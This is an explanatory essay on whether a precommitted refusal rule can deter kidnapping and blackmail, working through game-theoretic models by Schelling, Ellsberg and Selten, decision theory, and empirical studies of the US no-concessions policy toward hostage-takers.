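# Precommitment against blackmail and kidnapping: can a rule adopted in advance defeat coercion?

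## Why paying looks rational once a threat has been made

Precommitment means fixing one's later response in advance, so that one will carry it out even when another response would then be better. Used against kidnapping, blackmail and other extortion, it usually takes the form of a refusal rule. A person, a family or a government resolves never to comply with a threat, whatever the cost in a particular case, and makes this known to anyone who might threaten them. The hope is that a kidnapper who expects no ransom will not kidnap anyone.

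The subject belongs partly to game theory, the study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, and partly to decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose. The American economists Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg worked out much of the basic analysis in the 1950s, when the threats on most people's minds were nuclear. Philosophers have since argued over whether it can be rational to stick to a rule of refusing once a threat has been made and refusing will clearly cause harm. That argument makes sense only in comparison with the ordinary case, in which the target (the person or body from whom the threatener demands something) has no rule, does what seems best at the time, and often pays.

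A threat here is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished such threats from announcements of what the speaker would want to do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked. Someone who makes this kind of threat has "no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after".

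### The kidnapping game

Suppose a kidnapper is thinking of abducting a member of a family and demanding $100,000. The family would pay up to $1,000,000 to save the hostage's life. The abduction costs the kidnapper $20,000 in effort and risk, whatever the outcome. Killing the hostage costs him a further $10,000, because the police will search harder and a court will punish him more severely. The two sides meet only once, and both know these figures.

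The kidnapper moves first and decides whether to abduct someone. If he does, the family learns of it and either pays or refuses. The kidnapper sees their choice, then either kills or releases the hostage. The game can end in five ways.

| Course of events | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| He abducts, they pay, he releases | +$80,000 | −$100,000 |
| He abducts, they pay, he kills | +$70,000 | −$1,100,000 |
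| He abducts, they refuse, he releases | −$20,000 | 0 |
| He abducts, they refuse, he kills | −$30,000 | −$1,000,000 |

These numbers leave out the family's distress, which is considerable even when the hostage comes home.

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction. They first work out what the person making the last decision would do, then take that as known when they analyze the decision before it.

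By the last move, the kidnapper has already spent the $20,000. Whether or not he has the ransom, killing the hostage would gain him nothing and cost him $10,000, so he releases the hostage. The family can foresee this, so it refuses to pay, because paying would cost it $100,000 and refusing would cost it nothing. The kidnapper can foresee the refusal too, and since an abduction would leave him $20,000 poorer, he doesn't attempt one.

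So a kidnapper who cares only about these sums and has made no binding commitment cannot profit from kidnapping. However, another pair of plans also looks stable. The kidnapper plans to abduct and to kill if the family refuses to pay, and the family plans to pay. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory. Its weakness is that the kidnapper never has to carry out his plan to kill, and would not want to if the family refused.

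The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, to exclude equilibria of this kind. Each player's plan must be the best one from every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates the idea with a firm that threatens a price war against any rival entering its markets. The rival works out that the war would cost the firm more than it was worth, so it enters.

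Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, applied the same method to ransom demands. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game and extend it. The kidnapper demands a sum D, the family offers some amount C, and the kidnapper either accepts the offer or kills the hostage. Selten assumed that the police are equally likely to catch him in both cases. On that assumption he never has a rational ground for killing, just as in the simpler game above, and Selten had to add the danger as a separate ingredient. His kidnapper may kill non-rationally, out of dissatisfaction with a low offer, with probability

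α = a(1 − C/D),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If the family offers nothing, the probability is a; if it offers the full demand, the probability is zero.

Iqbal and colleagues drop the assumption that the kidnapper faces the same risk of capture whether he kills or releases his hostage. Release remains his best choice if the police are likelier to catch him after a killing, but killing may become the better choice if they are likelier to catch him after a release. The latter could happen because a living hostage can be a witness. Schelling describes a kidnapper and a prisoner who would both prefer a release and who search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence. The example rules out such cases by setting the cost of killing at $10,000.

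### How likely must the killing be?

A real family cannot be sure that the kidnapper is as calculating as the backward induction argument assumes. It has to act on a probability, and the usual tool is expected value, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Let p be the probability that the kidnapper kills the victim if the family refuses, and assume he keeps his word if it pays. Paying costs $100,000 and refusing has an expected cost of p × $1,000,000, so the two are equal when p is 10%. If the family puts p at 5%, refusing costs $50,000 on average and it should refuse; at 30%, refusing costs $300,000 and it should pay. If the kidnapper might also kill after being paid, the family should pay only if payment reduces the chance of death by more than ten percentage points.

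Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had described such a threshold in public lectures in Boston in 1959. The mathematician Bill Casselman reconstructs the calculation in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. In his example, the victim loses 0 if he resists and the threatener backs down, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and is punished. The victim should therefore comply whenever he thinks the chance of being punished for resisting is above one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, and it equals the loss from complying divided by the loss from the punishment. For the family, that is $100,000 over $1,000,000, the same 10% as before. Casselman warns that nobody can measure such things precisely in real life.

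Selten's model gives a similar answer by a different route. The highest demand that the family will meet in full, which is also the kidnapper's best demand, is

D = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)],

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and q is the probability that the police catch the kidnapper. If a is zero, so is the ransom. With W at $1,000,000 and no chance of capture, a demand of exactly $100,000 requires a to be one ninth, or about 11%. The figure is slightly above 10% because Selten's family can also offer part of the sum, and it has to find the last dollar worth paying. Better policing has an odd effect here. If the police catch the kidnapper after a release, the family gets its money back, so a higher q makes it willing to pay more and raises the demand. The kidnapper's overall expected gain still falls.

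The threshold makes the kidnapper's task much easier than it first appears. Backward induction puts the chance of a killing at zero, but he only has to raise the family's estimate above 10%, not convince them that he will certainly kill.

### What makes a costly threat believable

Ellsberg opened his first lecture with a robbery from December 1958. A "little old lady" passed a note to a New York bank teller, claiming that her glass held acid and that she would throw it at him unless he gave her what she wanted. He handed over $3,420. The economist Tim Harford points out in *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), his column on the lecture, that the teller could probably have refused safely. Throwing acid would only have brought the woman a longer sentence, and when the police arrested her at a later robbery, her glass held tap water. But the money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost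 almost nothing by complying. His critical risk was therefore close to zero, and even a faint suspicion that she meant it was enough to make paying rational.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the published text of that lecture, argues that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off or be irrational. It lists four ways around this problem, and each has a counterpart in the kidnapping game.

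The kidnapper can bind himself irrevocably. He might leave the hostage with an accomplice who has orders to kill at a fixed hour, and then put himself out of reach. He can also put up a forfeit, something he will lose if he backs down. In the example, any forfeit worth more than $10,000 is enough, because he then loses more by releasing the hostage after a refusal than by killing. If a gang kidnaps regularly, its reputation may already serve as such a forfeit, since a single unpunished refusal could damage it. Schelling discusses both devices, including the use of an agent whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat.

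Ellsberg's other techniques work on what the target believes. The threatener can leave the victim unsure of what would be rational for the threatener to do. The family in the example knows that killing the hostage would cost the kidnapper $10,000, but a real family would not know this, and a hint that the hostage has seen the kidnapper's face may be enough to make it unsure. The threatener can also appear irrational, or actually be so, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The constant a in Selten's model represents much the same thing, a chance that the kidnapper will act against his own interest, and everything he earns in the model depends on it.

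These methods differ in whether the kidnapper would carry out the threat. A kidnapper who has bound himself to kill, or would forfeit enough by backing down, will do it if the family refuses. One who only seems unstable may well not, but he profits because even a small chance that he will kill can be enough to make the family pay. Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art, and did not think logic could settle whether a given threat would work, since the estimates on both sides are subjective.

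### Why two theories of rational choice agree on paying

In the worst case for the family, the kidnapper has bound himself, and the family is certain that he will kill the hostage if it refuses and release the hostage if it pays. Paying has an expected value of −$100,000, and refusing has an expected value of −$1,000,000.

This result might seem to depend on what expected value should measure, which decision theorists disagree about. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act whose performance would be the best news about how things will turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts the two as efficacy and auspiciousness.

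EDT and CDT can give different recommendations when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a smoker who believes that smoking does not cause cancer and that a single gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Quitting would be evidence that the smoker lacks the gene, which counts in favour of quitting under EDT. But quitting would not prevent the cancer, so a follower of CDT who enjoys smoking would continue.

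In the kidnapping game, paying is rational under both CDT and EDT. Under CDT, it is rational because it causes the hostage's release. Under EDT, it is rational because the family's decision to pay is evidence that the hostage will live, while a refusal is evidence that the hostage will die.

A family that follows EDT loses one reason to refuse once it has received the ransom note. If kidnappers are good at picking families who pay, being a family that refuses is usually evidence of never having had to deal with a kidnapper. But this family already knows that the abduction took place, so its refusal cannot be evidence that it didn't. At most, refusing would show that the kidnapper had misjudged the family, which does not help the hostage.

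### Worse off by choosing well

At the first move, the kidnapper knows that his threat will be believable and that a family of this sort pays. Abducting someone brings him $80,000 and staying at home brings him nothing, so he abducts. The family pays and ends up $100,000 poorer, even though it made its best choice when its turn came. If he had expected the family to refuse anyway, he would have stayed at home and it would have lost nothing.

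A kidnapper acts on a prediction of whether the family will pay. By the time the family chooses, the kidnapping has already happened, and paying is the less harmful way out. But the expectation of payment led to the kidnapping, and any comparison of paying and refusing that starts from the ransom note leaves this out.

Blackmail has the same structure. Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of a newer theory under which the target should refuse to pay. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her, both of them suffer, so paying hush money is better for him. Stormy knows this, so she has every reason to blackmail him. She would leave him alone if she knew he would expose her even though it would hurt him too. Schwarz reports that decision theorists commonly accept that in some situations a person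 would be better off irrational, and he thinks Donald should pay.

Even a defender of CDT can accept that a person's character before the threat matters. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already rewarded those it expected to pass up a sure $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article allows that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to pass up the money, although passing it up is irrational when the moment comes. For the family with the ransom note, it is too late to cultivate such a disposition. The remaining question is whether the family could have changed the outcome by deciding earlier, before the kidnapper chose whom to abduct.

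## How a rule fixed in advance removes the reason to kidnap

Suppose that years earlier, before any kidnapper took an interest in the family, it adopted a refusal rule that it cannot break, and everyone in the area knows this. The game now has an extra move at the start. A kidnapper who abducts someone from this family will spend $20,000 and receive nothing, and if he then kills the hostage, he will lose $30,000 in total. He loses nothing by staying at home, so he does. The family keeps its money and never has to act on its rule.

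A firm can adopt the same rule for its employees abroad, and a state for its citizens. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, call the refusal to negotiate with hostage-takers one of the pillars of American antiterrorism policy, and they justify it by the same reasoning, that hostage-takers who have nothing to gain will stop. They also point out that terrorists have kept taking hostages and that even the staunchest governments have broken their word, so the argument must leave something out.

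Without a rule, the kidnapper acts first and the family has to respond to what he has done, usually by paying. With a rule, the family's answer is already fixed when he starts planning, so he has to plan around it. Adopting the rule the day after the abduction would be much less useful, because the kidnapper has already spent his $20,000. He might release the hostage on learning that no money will come, but if he has already bound himself to kill if he isn't paid, the new rule only ensures that the hostage dies.

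### Four conditions

The rule can prevent a kidnapping only if it binds the family, the kidnapper learns of it and believes it, and his decision depends on it.

A family that merely announces it will never pay is not bound by the announcement. When the ransom note arrives, the family will still lose $100,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it will pay. The announcement is an empty threat by Selten's test, and a kidnapper who reasons backwards from the end of the game will ignore it.

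If the rule binds the family but the kidnapper has never heard of it, the family is worse off than it would be without the rule. He abducts someone anyway, and the family cannot pay the $100,000 that would have freed the hostage.

A kidnapper who has heard of the rule may still think it is a bluff. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that everyone has an interest in seeming unwilling to give in, whatever they would really do, so a rational threatener should only be swayed by strong enough signals. If the kidnapper wrongly thinks the family is bluffing, the result is as bad as if he had never heard of the rule. In a single encounter, a bluff that kidnappers believe would be better for the family than a real commitment, because it deters just as well and the family can still pay if deterrence fails. But it is hard to make kidnappers believe the bluff, especially after the family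 has paid once.

Finally, the kidnapper has to care whether the family will pay. A responsive threatener makes a threat only if he expects the target to comply, while an unresponsive one makes it regardless. *Calculating Terror* (Laster 2013), a master's thesis on hostage-taking, models two types of terrorist who differ in this way. The "kidnapper" wants a ransom and takes hostages only if he believes the government will bargain. The "killer" always takes hostages and always kills them, even when the government meets his demands.

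There is some evidence that terrorists respond to incentives. Sandler and Arce cite the introduction of metal detectors at airports in January 1973, after which terrorists immediately turned from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. But terrorists could respond to metal detectors and not to a refusal rule, because a detector makes an attack harder to carry out, while a refusal rule only makes a successful attack less rewarding. The change of method also suggests that a deterred kidnapper may move on to another target, whereas in the simple game he does nothing.

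The rule can also cover too few people. If the family cannot pay but a rich uncle can, a responsive kidnapper will send the ransom note to the uncle, because the kidnapper's decision depends on whether anyone will pay, not just whether the family will.

### What can make a rule bind

One way to bind the family is to punish it for paying. Sandler and Arce think a government needs a similar constraint, such as a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment, to stop it from going back on its policy. Paying leaves the family $900,000 better off than losing the hostage, so the penalty must exceed $900,000 to make refusal the better choice. If the authorities discover only half of all ransoms, the penalty must exceed $1,800,000. The kidnapper can bind himself with a much smaller forfeit of a little over $10,000.

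The penalty need not be money. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005), a chapter of a game theory textbook, uses nuisance suits (meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement) to show that certain non-monetary payoffs can help a player. A family that would feel deeply ashamed of funding a criminal gang has a reason to refuse that no court needs to enforce. But a kidnapper has good reason to doubt that the shame would outweigh a relative's life.

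Another way is to make payment impossible. The family could put its fortune into a trust that cannot release large sums at short notice, or a court could freeze its accounts as soon as the police hear of an abduction. Frozen assets leave the family no decision to make during the kidnapping, but friends may lend it the money, and a freeze that starts only when the police find out gives the family a strong reason not to tell them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a more thorough version, in which a potential target holds less of its wealth as money and builds up resources that are useless to a threatener, such as knowledge.

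The family could also delegate the decision to a trustee or a bank, with instructions never to pay. Schelling described threateners who use agents in this way, and delegation works just as well for the target of a threat. The agent must have no strong attachment to the hostage, and the family must not be able to dismiss the agent or change the instructions after the ransom note arrives. If it can, a kidnapper will expect the agent only to delay payment.

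Reputation binds in a different way, because paying one ransom can encourage more kidnappings and so end up costing more than the ransom itself. In the example, refusing is cheaper only if paying would lead to more than nine further ransoms of $100,000. A state, or an oil company with thousands of employees in a dangerous region, might face that many kidnappings, but a single family probably never will.

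Making a pledge public adds a further reason to keep it, because whoever breaks it loses credibility as well as money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the American policy on ransom demands from terrorists as an example. In Laster's model, a "strong" government never gives in, and she suggests this might be because voters would remove a government that did. Such a government has reason to keep its pledge at every point in the game, so it needs no other commitment device.

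### How sure the kidnapper has to be

None of these devices is perfect, so a kidnapper will usually think there is some chance of getting his money. Call that chance r, and assume he always kills the hostage if the family refuses. He gains $80,000 with probability r and loses $30,000 otherwise, so an abduction is worth his while only if

r × 80,000 > (1 − r) × 30,000.

Solving for r gives

r > (20,000 + 10,000) / (100,000 + 10,000),

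or about 27%. The top of the fraction is what he loses if the family refuses, the cost of the abduction plus the cost of the killing. The bottom is the difference that payment makes to him, since it brings in the ransom and also spares him the killing.

The family therefore doesn't have to convince him completely. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that they will follow the rule and a 20% chance that they will pay, he expects to lose $8,000 and doesn't attempt the kidnapping. If he thinks the chance that they will follow the rule is only 60%, he expects to gain $14,000 and goes ahead.

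A kidnapper who would release the hostage after a refusal is somewhat harder to deter. He loses only the $20,000 he spent on the abduction, so he goes ahead whenever he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%.

The size of the demand matters more. This family would pay up to $1,000,000 if it were free to, so a kidnapper who suspects a bluff might as well ask for $500,000. His threshold then falls to 30,000/510,000, or about 6%, and the family has to make him at least 94% sure that it will refuse. A rule that would protect a family of modest means may not protect a rich one, even if kidnappers believe both families equally.

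Harsher punishment raises the threshold instead. If the courts and the police raise the expected cost of a killing from $10,000 to $60,000, with the demand back at $100,000, the threshold rises from 27% to 50%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists the ratio of a threatener's potential gain to his potential loss as one of three factors that determine whether extortion works well. A refusal rule makes the gain less likely and the threat of prosecution increases the potential loss, so a weak rule can be enough to deter him where the punishment is severe.

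The same threshold applies when kidnappers cannot tell families apart and must judge by how families generally behave. Suppose some families in a town would pay and others have an unbreakable rule against paying. As long as more than 27% would pay, kidnapping is profitable, and families with the rule are as likely to become victims as anyone else. They suffer more, because they lose the hostage. Once the proportion falls below 27%, kidnapping becomes unprofitable and everyone is safe, including the families who would have paid. Each family is therefore tempted to let its neighbours adopt the rule instead.

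### How many threats would come anyway

Even if the rule deters most kidnappers, some will kidnap regardless, and others won't know about the rule or will wrongly doubt that the family will follow it. Whether the family gains on balance depends on how many such kidnappers there are.

Without a rule against paying, 100 kidnappings at a ransom of $100,000 each would cost the victims' families $10,000,000. Suppose all these families adopt the rule, and that kidnappers who still come would release the hostage for the ransom but always kill when refused. If each death counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and five kidnappings still happen, the families lose the equivalent of $5,000,000, half as much as before. If twenty happen, they lose the equivalent of $20,000,000 and would have been better off paying. The losses under the two policies are equal at ten kidnappings.

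In general, if s is the share of threats that would come anyway, D is the demand and H is the harm, the rule is worth having only if s × H is less than D, or

s < D/H.

Ellsberg's critical risk is the same fraction, also 10% in the example, but it concerns the chance that this kidnapper will carry out his threat. The new threshold concerns the share of kidnappers whom the rule fails to deter, which the family has to estimate before any of them has appeared.

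A larger harm makes the rule harder to justify. If the family would pay $5,000,000 to save the hostage and the kidnapper still asks for $100,000, the rule has to prevent more than 98% of kidnappings to be worth having. The table shows the largest share of threats that can still occur before the rule leaves the target worse off.

| Harm if the hostage dies | Demand of $100,000 | Demand of $500,000 |
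|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 10% | 50% |
| $5,000,000 | 2% | 10% |
| $10,000,000 | 1% | 5% |

A rule of never paying is weakest against small demands backed by terrible threats. If the demand is close to the most the family would pay to get the hostage back, paying gains them little, so the rule can be worth having even if it deters only a minority of kidnappers.

Two of the assumptions are unfavourable to the rule. Some refused kidnappers will back down, and if only half of those refused kill the hostage, the threshold doubles to 20%. Others, like Laster's killer, will murder the hostage whether or not they are paid. Refusing to pay them saves the ransom and doesn't change the hostage's fate, so they shouldn't count towards s.

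### Adding the rule to Selten's game

In Selten's game, as Iqbal and colleagues restate it, the family may offer less than the kidnapper demands, but a lower offer makes him more likely to lose his temper and kill the hostage. The game does not include a refusal rule, but one is easy to add, and the result favours refusal more than the example above does.

In this game, the kidnapper's only costs come after the abduction, from prison and from the consequences of a killing. Suppose the police have a 10% chance of catching him, and he values the punishment for kidnapping without murder at −$200,000. As before, the family would lose $1,000,000 if the hostage died, and a, the chance of a killing if the family offers nothing, is one ninth. His best demand is then about $111,000. The family pays in full, and his expected gain, allowing for the chance of capture, is $80,000.

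If the kidnapper asks for more, the family offers less. It bargains over demands up to about $139,000 and offers nothing above that, because each added dollar would reduce the danger too little. The kidnapper's expected payoff is then negative, because he receives no ransom but still risks prison and may kill the hostage in a rage.

An ordinary family puts him in this position only if he demands too much. A family with a refusal rule puts him there whatever he demands, so no demand is worth making and he does not kidnap. Only a punishment severe enough to outweigh the ransom protects a family without a rule. With these figures, the kidnapper would have to value that punishment at worse than −$1,000,000.

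Refusing also costs the family only slightly more than paying here. If a kidnapper comes despite the rule, the family faces a one in nine chance of losing the hostage, an expected loss of about $111,000. Paying would have cost it $100,000 on average, since it has a 10% chance of getting the ransom back. The rule therefore reduces the family's expected loss as long as fewer than 90% of kidnappings would still happen under it, compared with 10% in the earlier example. In general, the threshold for this game is 1/(1 + a), which never falls below one half.

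The contrast comes from the size of the demand relative to the danger. Selten's kidnapper demands the most that the family will pay in full, so the family is almost indifferent between paying and refusing. The kidnapper in the earlier example is certain to kill, and could have demanded nearly ten times as much. Real kidnappers presumably fall somewhere between the two, and how far a family should trust a refusal rule depends heavily on where they fall.

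Selten also extended his model to explain how many kidnappings take place. The number depends on how many profitable opportunities there are and how likely someone is to recognise one. In these terms, a believable rule makes kidnapping a member of the family unprofitable. If nobody has heard of the rule, the kidnapping still looks profitable even though it isn't.

### Lapan and Sandler on governments and terrorists

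In Selten's model, the family has no security guards, and the kidnapper wants only money and his own freedom. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) drop both simplifications to ask when a government would want to commit itself to never negotiating.

In their model, the government moves first and decides how much to spend on deterrence, meaning measures that make hostages harder to seize. The terrorists then estimate the chance that a raid will succeed and the chance that the government will give in if it does. They attack if their expected payoff is positive. If they take hostages, the government either concedes or refuses.

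The terrorists' choice can be put in symbols. Let f be the probability that the raid fails and r the probability that the government concedes once they hold hostages. Let F, G and N be what the terrorists gain from a failed raid, a concession and a refusal. They attack if

f × F + (1 − f) × [r × G + (1 − r) × N] > 0.

A pledge that everyone believes sets r to zero and removes G, the value of a concession, from the calculation. If the terrorists lose from both a failed raid and a refusal, the remaining terms are all negative and they do not attempt a kidnapping. Supporters of the pledge have this case in mind.

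According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works only if the terrorists find it credible, neither side is uncertain about the payoffs, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on deterrence to prevent successful raids. They consider all four assumptions suspect.

A government's pledge never to concede is hard to believe because the government makes it before knowing whom the terrorists will take. Suppose a concession would cost the government the equivalent of $50 million, mostly through later kidnappings, and it values the loss of a typical hostage at $10 million. It expects to refuse, and says so. If terrorists then seize a school and the government puts that loss at $200 million, conceding becomes much the better choice, and the government will concede unless something prevents it.

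Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it is the best policy when adopted but no longer the best when it has to be carried out. Sandler and Arce give two examples. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists took hostage at Maalot in May 1974, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages.

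Terrorists can foresee this too, so a pledge that holds only for ordinary hostages gives them a reason to look for extraordinary ones. If the government wrote an exception into the rule, they would know whom to take. A government that wants to remove that incentive has to commit to refusing even in the worst case it can imagine, when its citizens would most want it to give in.

Even a fully binding pledge may fail to deter terrorists who want publicity. Suppose they value a failed raid at −40 and a successful raid followed by a refusal at +60, because the siege will lead the news for a week. If half of all raids fail, they expect to gain 10 from an attack even though they are certain the government will refuse. More security can still deter them, since they expect to lose 10 if 70% of raids fail. But if they seek martyrdom, a failed raid also has a positive value. They then gain from either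 outcome, so neither the pledge nor the security will deter them.

Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997), in *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages*, also conclude from this line of work that a commitment not to concede will not necessarily prevent every attack, because attackers who want publicity or martyrdom may strike whatever the government does. The commitment can still be worth having where most hostage-takers want concessions. The threshold for s applies to governments as well as families, and when the harm is very large compared with the demand, a few publicity-seekers are enough to push s above it.

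Lapan and Sandler also consider a government that plays the game repeatedly, so that giving in now damages its reputation later. Laster takes their results to suggest that maintaining a reputation for never conceding might then be the best policy, but objects that Lapan and Sandler do not analyse the repeated game in detail. The value of a reputation may also depend on whether an attack has already happened. Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013) model terrorism as a war of attrition and find that terrorists are less likely to start a conflict with a government that appears tougher. After a first attack, however, the government's expected payoff from then on does not depend on how tough it appeared beforehand.

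## What no-ransom policies have done in practice

The closest real counterpart to a refusal rule is the American policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. It dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. At a press conference, President Nixon said of giving in to such demands, "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The terrorists heard the news and within hours killed two Americans and a Belgian.

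Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, describes how Nixon's answer to one question became general policy. Jenkins began working on the subject in the 1970s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He writes that before Khartoum, the U.S. government mainly wanted to keep host governments responsible for freeing kidnapped diplomats, and that deterrence became the chief justification only later. Nixon's answer could at best warn future kidnappers, because those in Khartoum already had their hostages.

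The US no-concessions policy also has four exceptions, according to Gilbert's *‘No Concessions’?* (2019). The government negotiates when the captor is a state, and when the captive is a soldier, as in 2014, when it exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. It tolerates payments by other governments and private intermediaries. And it lets families and companies pay any group that it has not designated a foreign terrorist organisation. A kidnapper who wants cash can therefore still demand it from an employer or a relative.

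### Estimating the kidnappings that never happened

Kidnappings of Americans did not obviously fall after 1973. Jenkins counts 356 in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. But the count doesn't show how many there would have been if Washington had been more willing to pay.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tried to estimate this in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* by comparing three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the European Union without the United Kingdom, and ten "concessionaires" whose governments reportedly pay (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). The table gives the share of cases in which hostage-takers won a concession, as Jenkins reports it.

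| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions more often than kidnappers of people from countries thought to be more willing to make concessions. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions to free Americans, and that others were the Reagan administration's secret arms sales.

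The researchers used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to examine how much the terrorists' successes in negotiation raised the later rate of kidnapping. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as separate events that occur at random around some average rate. A changepoint is a date when that average shifts, and the model estimates from the data when the shifts occurred and how large they were.

They found that these successes encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26% and 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Todd Sandler, who also worked with Harvey Lapan on the theoretical model of governments and terrorists, said in a university press release that each hostage a government frees by giving in leads to roughly one more abduction (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*).

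The top figure, 87%, is the increase in kidnappings that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by conceding less often. It gives an estimate of s, the share of threats that would come despite a refusal rule. If conceding raises kidnappings by 87%, there would be about 53 kidnappings under a policy of refusing for every 100 under a policy of conceding. With the lower estimate of 64%, there would be 61. So even on the evidence most favourable to refusal, more than half of the kidnappings would still happen. The family in the earlier example could tolerate only 10%. A government may be able to tolerate more, because it loses more than the money when it pays a ransom that also funds the terrorists' next attacks.

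The estimates for the European Union and for the concessionaires are not independent, because eight of the ten concessionaires are also in the European group.

### Why other researchers see no deterrence

RAND researchers in the 1970s found little evidence that no-ransom policies deterred kidnapping. Brazil's government released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador, 40 the next year for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss one, so giving in seems to have invited larger demands. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused kidnappers' demands. Argentina's government refused too, and guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives, whose employers paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins attributes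 this mainly to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

He also reviews two later studies that disagree with Brandt and colleagues. In 2015, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found little evidence that jihadists choose their victims by nationality. In 2017, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman of New America, a think tank, examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

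Critics of the American policy point out that Americans are the most frequent Western victims in Jenkins's figures, with the British second. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because Americans travel widely and many terrorists have reasons other than ransom to kidnap them. Sandler accepts that Americans will be the main target whatever the policy, and argues only that there would be more victims if the government paid ransoms.

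A more serious disagreement is over how kidnappers pick their victims. If they seize whichever foreigner they come across, as Loertscher and Milton think, a policy that applies to one nationality cannot influence whom they take. Gilbert doubts that they are so indiscriminate. Dozens of former fighters from the Colombian guerrilla army FARC told her that they had planned their kidnappings carefully and had taken some people for ransom and others for political concessions. She also notes that the Islamic State asked for several million euros for each European hostage but more than $100 million for the Americans James Foley and Steven Sotloff. It may have deliberately set those demands too high because it wanted the Americans for its execution videos. If so, it took nationality into account, but a refusal to pay would not have deterred it.

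Geography makes the effect of ransom policies harder to measure. According to French Foreign Ministry figures that Gilbert quotes, the number of French citizens abducted abroad rose from 11 to 59 a year between 2004 and 2008. France's reputation for paying could explain the rise, but so could the location of the kidnappers. Al-Qaeda's affiliate was operating in former French North Africa, where, as Jenkins points out, there were more French people to kidnap. A fair comparison would need the number of each country's citizens within the kidnappers' reach, which basic victim counts do not include.

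Records of ransom payments are no better. Governments hide the payments they make, companies and families rarely disclose theirs, and nobody has identified the kidnappers in 118 of the 356 American cases. The press-freedom campaigner Joel Simon dismissed the 2016 study because its data came from media reports. Gilbert replies that the studies Simon prefers also rely on media reports.

A government's public position is a poor guide to what it does. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, note that the G8 countries pledged in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, and that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards. It is better to classify countries by what they conceded, but the differences between them are small. In 2001–2013, kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of cases involving American hostages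 and 24% of cases involving hostages from countries classified as making concessions.

So these studies compare governments that sometimes give in with governments that give in somewhat more often, and none includes a government with an unbreakable rule. Whether a gap between 11% and 24% matters depends on how likely payment must be for a kidnapping to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a kidnapper who planned to demand $100,000 needed at least a 27% chance of payment, so he would leave both groups alone. One who planned to demand $500,000 needed only 6%, so he would attack both. In the data, neither kidnapper would appear to respond to policy, although neither would attack if everyone believed the rule.

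The data also don't include what kidnappers believed. According to Jenkins, some terrorists took rescues and escapes for disguised deals, so even a government that never paid might not have convinced them that it wouldn't. If a country's rule did convince everyone, there would be hardly any kidnappings to study, and a researcher would struggle to tell whether the rule had worked or nobody had wanted to kidnap that country's citizens anyway.

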